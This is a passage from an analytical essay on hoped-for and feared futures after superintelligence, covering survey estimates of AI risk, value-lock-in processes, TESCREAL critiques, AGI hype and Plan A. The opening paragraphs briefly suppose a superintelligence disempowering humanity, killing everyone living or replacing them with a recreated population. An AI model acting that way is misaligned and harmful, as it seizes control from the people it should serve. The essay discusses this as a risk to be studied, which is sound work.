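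Both sides reason from how people treat one another and other animals, which may be weak evidence of how an AI would behave. The case also depends on exactly what the AI cares about, since it might value humanity without valuing the individuals alive at the time. If it wanted the Earth's material quickly, it could scan everyone's brains and revive them later, or keep only human genes and cultural records and recreate humanity from those. The author accepts that the second option would kill everyone now living. The people who eventually enjoyed the comfortable future might then be a replacement population.

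Whether this future is a disaster depends on what someone wanted from superintelligence. A person who hoped for a thousand healthy years might get them. On MacAskill's scale, the same future is a catastrophe nearly as bad as extinction, because people would have lost control of almost everything that could have had value. That judgement assumes that the AIs would do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe. Nate Soares thinks this assumption is right, partly because he thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that fewer than one in a hundred superintelligences built at random would be conscious. If he is wrong about that, the AIs' own lives might be good and the loss much smaller.

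### Kindness and competition

Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can survive competition, even if people stay in control and give those values to their AIs. A society that spends part of its income on art, leisure and care for the weak has less left to invest. A rival that cares only about growth could gradually overtake it without breaking any law. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar pressure on states and companies that keep serving people.

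The share of resources the rival ends up with depends on how long growth can continue. Suppose a kind society starts with 99 per cent of all resources and a ruthless one with 1 per cent. Investments double each round. The ruthless society reinvests everything, while the kind one spends a tenth of its gains, so it grows by 90 per cent a round instead of 100. If growth never stopped, the kind society's share would shrink to almost nothing. But after about 48 rounds, the two together would be using all the Sun's light, and the kind society would still have 89 per cent of the total. If the ruthless society had started with a third of the resources, it would have ended with about 85 per cent.

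A good society could also copy its rival. If it mainly wanted to create as much happiness as possible and didn't mind when, it could invest everything at first and spend the proceeds after growth had ended. This wouldn't work for values that can't wait, such as giving living people enough to eat or letting children have a childhood. It also wouldn't help a society that refused to use some of its rival's methods, such as mistreating digital workers or threatening to create suffering. And a society that did nothing but invest for a very long time might forget what it was saving for or come to value growth for its own sake.

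Readers of the LessWrong essay disagree about how often the greediest competitor wins. One expects greedy AIs to outcompete restrained ones unless someone coordinates them. Another observes that the chief executive of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord or a drug dealer, so maximum selfishness can't be the best strategy everywhere. A third replies that chief executives behave well because they live in states with laws. This reply is convincing, and it applies even more in space, where whoever reaches a galaxy first might keep it. Good values would be most likely to prevail where rules limited what competitors could do to win. But whoever enforced those rules would also need good values, because they would have enormous power.

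### What the stated probabilities mean

In a 2022 essay with Rob Bensinger, Soares published probabilities with unusually precise definitions. They sorted possible futures into seven groups. The table shows Soares's estimates for a world in which humans never build superintelligence or greatly increase their own intelligence. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that aliens, or AI built by aliens, would overpower such a humanity, so he also gave estimates for a world where this never happens. The percentages below are converted from his odds.

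| Outcome | Definition | No superintelligence | Same, with no interference from aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
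| Conscious "meh" | Less good than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

The last column adds up to an 82 per cent chance of at least a weak utopia, while MacAskill puts the chance of Flourishing at 10 per cent or less. Both estimates could be right, because a weak utopia need not reach any minimum percentage of the best possible future's value. Soares thinks that giving up superintelligence for ever would probably make the future worse by orders of magnitude, so a future that he calls a weak utopia might be worth less than 1 per cent of the best on MacAskill's scale.

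Their deeper disagreement is about what alignment includes. In Soares's hopeful scenario, people have solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, so a very good future follows almost by definition. For MacAskill, a superintelligence could faithfully carry out people's mistaken wishes. A very good future is therefore likely if alignment means what Soares means by it, but may be unlikely if it means only that an AI obeys its owners. Soares expects people to fail at alignment by default, so his hopeful scenario is little evidence of how likely a good future is overall.

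Surveys collect many more opinions, but usually about less precisely defined outcomes. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2016 and cover people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In the 2023 round, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones.

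Researchers answered the latest round of the survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives their estimates of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 per cent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

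A 10 per cent chance of disaster doesn't imply a 90 per cent chance of utopia. As a reader of Hanania points out, the remaining 90 per cent includes futures in which AI never becomes superhuman and not much changes. It may also include the common-sense utopia, in which digital minds are mistreated. Comfortable disempowerment is harder to classify, because one researcher might count it as a severe loss of power and another might not. The two could then give opposite answers while expecting the same future.

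These numbers are judgements because no known civilisation has built a superintelligence, so nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Forecasters also cannot test their reliability on this question in the usual way, by comparing many past predictions with what happened. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Soares likewise called his own numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, but gave them because they are more informative than words such as "unlikely".

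The researchers' answers also change with the wording. In the latest survey, they gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since they publish less than they used to. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The others could still take a small risk of extinction seriously while worrying more about something else.

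People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome, which weakens estimates of how likely one is. One reader of Soares's essay gave up answering its questions because it was unclear whose values to use, and Bensinger advised the reader to use their own. An average of such answers would combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about ethics, and nobody could tell how much of each it contained. The belief that a superintelligence would solve humanity's problems is also open to dispute. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines claims that people should accept more climate damage now because a superintelligence will repair it later, and finds too little reason to think that a system capable of solving such problems is close.

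### Choosing a process

People who can't say which future is best can still try to choose a good way of deciding. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence would follow the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes converged. All humans would have equal weight at the start, but the weighting could change if people would want that on reflection.

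Bensinger predicts that it would hardly matter whose mind the process started from. He expects that his own extrapolated self would want to include everyone, so starting with him alone should lead to the same result as starting with all of humanity. This may be true of him, but a person whose deepest wish is for one religion to prevail might still want that after much thought. If so, the result would depend on who was included at the start.

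MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", in which people would do the thinking themselves. Humanity would first reach a stable state, safe from catastrophe, and then debate what kind of society is best before doing anything irreversible. Ord's figures on receding galaxies suggest that humanity would have time for this debate. MacAskill no longer assumes that it has to be long, because superintelligences could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years. But people who wanted to settle space immediately would have to wait, and somebody would have to stop them if they refused.

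MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, and treats the long reflection as one possible version of it. In his essay for Forethought, he defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If Flourishing is at most 10 per cent, reaching viatopia would make the future of a surviving humanity at least five times better in expectation. The definition leaves open how to reach viatopia, so he also looks for things that would help a society whatever it later decided to aim for. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever their other aims, such as health and freedom of thought. For a society, MacAskill's provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add institutions that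 keep many futures possible, encourage people to examine their values and help better arguments to win.

A commenter on the essay doubts that humanity could agree on any of this, arguing that if people could productively discuss where they wanted to go, they would have done so already. This is too pessimistic about rules, since people who disagree deeply about religion have often agreed on how to vote or trade. But it is a fair concern about any plan that requires everyone to reach the same conclusion first.

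A reflective process also has values built into it. A liberal philosopher will see a society that invites everyone to question their beliefs as progress, but someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may think it destroys faith. Even the wish to keep options open isn't neutral, because some people think certain options, such as creating minds that can suffer, should be closed immediately and permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the choice of reflective process among the ways to lose most of the future's value. A society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss out on vast moral progress, or let its values drift until they were worthless.

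Extrapolated volition has the same problem with whose wishes count. If digital minds outnumbered humans by 99 to 1 and everyone's wishes counted equally, digital minds would supply 99 per cent of the wishes. If only humans' wishes counted, digital minds would depend entirely on human concern for them. The designers would have to decide whom to include before the process began, so they couldn't use its answer to decide.

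Some processes still assume less than others. Choosing how to vote on a law commits people to less than choosing the law, and a rule that later generations can repeal does less harm if it is wrong. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that society should never settle on a final answer, even after billions of years, and should always remain able to improve, which would protect it from locking in a mistake. But some questions get settled in practice while people are still thinking about them. If digital minds with feelings already exist, people will either own them or not while society reflects on their rights.

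## Do hopeful scenarios mislead people today?

Companies are already raising money on promises about the future after superintelligence. Some critics therefore worry less about whether the hopeful scenarios will come true than about how they affect people now.

### Eugenics and salvation

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, who has also argued against settling other stars, trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon surpass people), cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe and remaking it), Rationalism (a community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better), effective altruism (using evidence to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism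 (giving great weight to the far future).

Eugenicists first tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres says that some of them later asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human instead of creating a superior species. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

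In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), they found that the seven movements share origins and members, expect either paradise or doom, and have great influence in the technology industry. They also found the discriminatory attitudes of earlier eugenicists throughout the community, citing its preoccupation with IQ and the support some members have given to Charles Murray, whose work Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. Torres adds that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up imagine much the same utopia, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first.

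In *More Everything Forever*, Becker compares these hopes to a religion. *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Truthdig's favourable review of the book, takes its title from his phrase for them. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, points out that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality.

The historical link to eugenics is real, but it doesn't show that everyone in the seven movements shares one ideology. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan observes that many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space, but still finds the term useful for describing what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Similarly, an outsider may notice that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc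 Andreessen both expect minds descended from humanity to spread across the stars, even though they disagree about almost everything to do with AI.

Even a complete history of where these hopes came from would not show that they are false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which is valid regardless of why he wanted it. Whether a drug can slow ageing depends on what it does in the body, not on whether religions have also promised longer life. Becker's physical objections to Mars as a refuge would be just as strong if the people who wanted to go there had no ideology. A resemblance to religion does give readers a reason to check the evidence carefully, since people who long for something may accept weak arguments for it.

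The origins of these futures matter more when judging whether they would be good. Eugenicists were confident they knew which people were better, and anyone who proposes to improve human minds has to explain who will decide what counts as an improvement. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the argument to AI safety, and contends that the field's utopias are presented as liberating all of humanity but rest on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

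The published scenarios give this complaint some support. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the aligned superintelligence wants to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. Plan A's Epilogue instead gives everyone alive an equal claim to the galaxies. But in the 2030s the United States and China run Plan A between them, and other countries, where more than half of humanity lives, follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says these countries would have hardly any vote, and that including them isn't strictly necessary but is "a nice gesture".

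### Do the hopes distract people from present harms?

Gebru and Torres also say that the pursuit of AGI does damage now. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined use. Training such systems uses a great deal of energy and requires datasets too large for anyone to document. Gebru and Torres say the harm falls mainly on marginalised groups, and that companies escape blame for this harm by calling their work "safety". They recommend building systems with a clear, limited purpose.

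These complaints could be justified even if AGI eventually cured every disease, because they concern how companies build AI today. Some of the hopes also don't depend on a machine that can do everything. AlphaFold, Amodei's best example of AI in biology, does the kind of well-defined task that Gebru and Torres favour. But his forecast of a century's progress in a decade depends on general systems.

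A separate charge is distraction. A description of Becker's book carried by the Social Science Research Council says that fears of rogue AI come at the expense of work on problems such as climate change. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that, according to some AI ethics researchers, rich and powerful people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

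To show that these visions distract people, a critic would need evidence that money or attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. The available evidence about public opinion suggests otherwise. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, participants who read headlines about catastrophic risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. But the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, not how lawmakers and research funders divide their limited time and money. Gebru says that people with these beliefs were on the fringe of AI a decade earlier but now dominate its funding and are in effect preventing her from doing her job. This is one researcher's experience, but the experiments could not have detected the effect she describes.

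Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe AI could kill everyone within thirty years. Caring about the far future can even make climate change more important. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, which Brennan says would be a reason to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes if larger dangers did not exist. Brennan also points out that large funders in effective altruism usually divide their money between people alive now and people in the future.

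### What companies gain from promising abundance

In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AGI would probably greatly speed up science, that this might matter more than all its other effects, and that many goods would eventually become dramatically cheaper. In June Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, spoke of AGI curing terrible diseases, lengthening healthy lives and finding new sources of energy, after which people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Both men run organisations that are trying to build AGI and need enormous sums of money to do it.

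Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes both statements as examples of what he calls deep hype. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so investors can never say that it has failed, whereas ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. He sorts the uncertainties that sustain deep hype into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself, including when it will arrive and what it will be worth, and five concern its effects on things such as jobs, governments and human survival.

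He draws on public statements and documents from people who promote AGI, but doesn't explain how he chose them. He says he used ChatGPT to help find some of his sources. His evidence about money is still striking. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, saying the money would fund AGI research. According to reports he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion rather than by the system's abilities.

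This shows that great promises and great investments coincided, but not that the promises attracted the money. Investors could also have wanted a share of ChatGPT's revenue. A researcher could test the two explanations by interviewing investors or by comparing companies that promise AGI with similar companies that don't. Belsunces Gonçalves also gets the order of events wrong when describing the debate on regulation. The open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was dated 22 March 2023, eight weeks before the Senate hearing that he says it followed.

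His argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AGI is technically unfeasible, which would make every promise about it a fiction. Yet he cites both researchers who think present methods can't lead to AGI and others who think it already exists, and Chan and colleagues have since taken the automation of AI research seriously enough to model it. The second is that technology leaders are seeking control both when they oppose regulation and when they propose it. They may be, but then their position on regulation isn't evidence for or against his view.

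Dated scenarios are less open to the charge of deep hype because readers can compare their dates with events and with later scenarios. The hopeful branch of *AI 2027* had superintelligence arriving in 2028, while Plan A puts it in 2030 if there are no international controls. Belsunces Gonçalves could fairly call this another receding date, although the forecasters' median estimates were already later than the dates in their first story.

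*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks more closely at how such visions might affect regulation. It compares one manifesto from each of three groups on the future each text describes, who would gain or lose, its view of technology and how much choice it leaves people. The texts are one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), and one from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, which wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it.

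Of the three texts, only Andreessen's manifesto promises abundance. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that it presents free markets and new technology as the only route to prosperity, and regulators as an obstacle. They find the other two similarly narrow, since each presents disaster or injustice as almost certain unless people adopt its remedy. They also describe AI policy in the European Union and five countries, and see the accelerationist outlook in a 2025 American executive order on removing barriers to AI.

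Three texts can show how three influential authors argue, but not what their whole movements believe. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. Their comparison shows that some official documents resemble Andreessen's manifesto, but not that promises of abundance freed companies from rules. An ordinary wish for economic growth or fear of China could also explain that freedom.

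The promise that AI will save lives could mislead legislators about safety rules. Andreessen says that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths a slower AI fails to prevent are "a form of murder". If legislators accept this, almost any safety rule will look lethal to them. But the argument leaves out the possibility that AI itself will kill people. When Bostrom included that risk in his model, he found that waiting could be best even if only people now alive count.

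People can also use the same promise to argue for stricter rules. Alexander tells people who want rapid growth that Plan A, which slows AI down, would bring triple-digit growth in the 2030s and cures for cancer by 2035. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism, too, can strengthen faith in technology or prompt warnings about it.

When a company stands to gain from a promise, there is good reason to want evidence from somebody else. Drug companies profit from their claims about medicines, and some of the medicines work, but regulators require trials before anyone can sell them. Nobody can test post-scarcity abundance in advance, so investors and governments have less protection against exaggeration.

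### Racing for a permanent place

Hopeful scenarios could also do harm by changing people's goals. If people's wealth when AGI arrives fixes their place forever, each person has a reason to collect as much as possible beforehand. The critic of Plan A's Epilogue who objects to a permanent underclass expects people who believe this to take reckless bets, cut corners and fight any safety measure that might delay their reward.

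The incentive to rush depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose the head of an AI company scores extinction as 0 and a place among the winners as 100. If the company is careful, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and he has an even chance of being among the winners if people survive. If it rushes, the risk rises to 15 per cent, but his chance of being among the winners if people survive rises to 60 per cent. If he scores a place among the losers as 90, being careful gives him an average of about 86 points and rushing about 82. If he scores it as 20, being careful gives him 54 and rushing about 58. On these invented figures, rushing gives him the higher average if he scores a place among the losers below about 55.

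Fixed shares of wealth therefore need not cause a race if people expect even the smallest share to provide a good life. This is a practical argument for a guaranteed income or an equal division of space. It is also an argument for Alexander's jokes about owning a moon, if anxious investors believe them. For the same reason, a frightening description of the underclass could encourage the behaviour its author wants to prevent.

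The evidence that people already behave like this is anecdotal. The critic mentions memes about escaping the permanent underclass, but people can share memes without changing their careers. No published study appears to have measured whether people who expect wealth to freeze take more risks with AI or oppose safety rules more often than others do. Companies also have other reasons to hurry, including present profits, prestige and fear of their rivals. In *AI 2027*, fear of a Chinese rival is enough to make OpenBrain hurry.

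A survey of AI company employees could ask how permanent they expect wealth to be and whether they would support a pause. An experiment could give some readers a scenario in which ownership is fixed and others one in which later generations can redistribute property, and ask both groups how much risk they would accept. The expectation that wealth will be locked in is a plausible cause of racing, but nobody will know how important it is until someone does such research.

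The prospect of a permanent prize might even turn those who are behind against the race, because a company or country that expects to lose has a strong reason to want it stopped. Plan A relies on this when it assumes that China would welcome an enforced tie. People with few shares might also vote for controls on AI instead of buying more shares.

### Why describe success at all?

Alexander complains that most proposals on AI amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting to events as they come. He thinks people can't judge such proposals without knowing what future the proposals aim for. Kokotajlo told him that Plan A is meant as a minimum standard that rival plans should have to beat. When a politician calls for a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules to compete with China, or a job retraining programme, Alexander wants voters to ask where the policy would lead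 and whether that would be at least as good as Plan A. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future.

People can compare some policies without describing a whole future. A city can ban lead pipes without first defining its ideal society. Oldenburg and Papyshev would start from the harms and benefits of existing AI systems, test policies on a small scale and revise them as results come in, while treating distant scenarios as hypotheses. This works well when people can correct their mistakes, but it is less helpful for a decision to hand nuclear weapons to AIs or divide the galaxies, since nobody can test such a decision on a small scale and then start again.

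The comparison with Plan A can also be unfair. Plan A assumes that America makes only good choices, whereas a real retraining programme has to get through Congress. Suppose Plan A would be worth 100 points if governments followed it properly and 20 if they botched it, and the chance of their following it properly was one in ten. Its expected value would be 28 points, so a modest law certain to be worth 40 would be better. Plan A is a better standard for judging other visions of the future than for judging a single bill.

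Writing a vision down exposes it to criticism. Within weeks of Plan A's publication, a critic had found that its Epilogue lets rich people buy up other people's galaxies, and had proposed two ways to prevent this. Vaguer hopes are harder to examine. Brennan calls Torres's vision "opaque at best", because Torres recommends attunement to nature, humility and Indigenous wisdom but says little about how such a society would work. Torres has also called for slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to survive, and notes that only about half of all children used to reach the age of 15, compared with 96 per cent now. DAIR is more specific about research. It wants to pay community members who take part and to include them from the first idea to the published paper.

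According to Alexander, AI Futures Project took the part of its plan about dividing up space out of the main text because it worried that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Someone also warned him against calling the citizen's dividend a universal basic income.

There is a good case for moving the discussion of galaxies to the Epilogue and the Supplement, as AI Futures Project did, and the project hid nothing, because anyone can read both. A senator can decide whether American inspectors should visit Chinese data centres without having an opinion about settling other galaxies, and the decision about data centres comes decades earlier. Talk of galaxies could also prevent a useful agreement by making its supporters look eccentric. This worry is reasonable, since *Views on AI aren't binary* reports that some AI ethics researchers use the ideas behind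 such hopes to deny that alignment research is legitimate.

The move nevertheless fits badly with Alexander's own test, which is for voters to ask where a policy ends up. Plan A ends up with superintelligences helping governments to settle the stars. An official who reads only the main text may endorse the inspections without noticing that the Epilogue includes rules for dividing the universe. If those rules later became the obvious starting point for negotiations, few of the people who had approved the first steps would have discussed them.

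The authors' caution also suggests that publishing such visions can reduce support for a plan, at least among officials. Investors may react differently, which would explain why Hassabis can talk about colonising the galaxy while a policy group moves the subject to a supplement. The authors could have said briefly in the main text that Plan A eventually leads to the settlement of space, that they are unsure who should own space, and that the agreement on chips doesn't depend on the answer. Some officials would still have stopped reading there, but the rest would have known what they were supporting.
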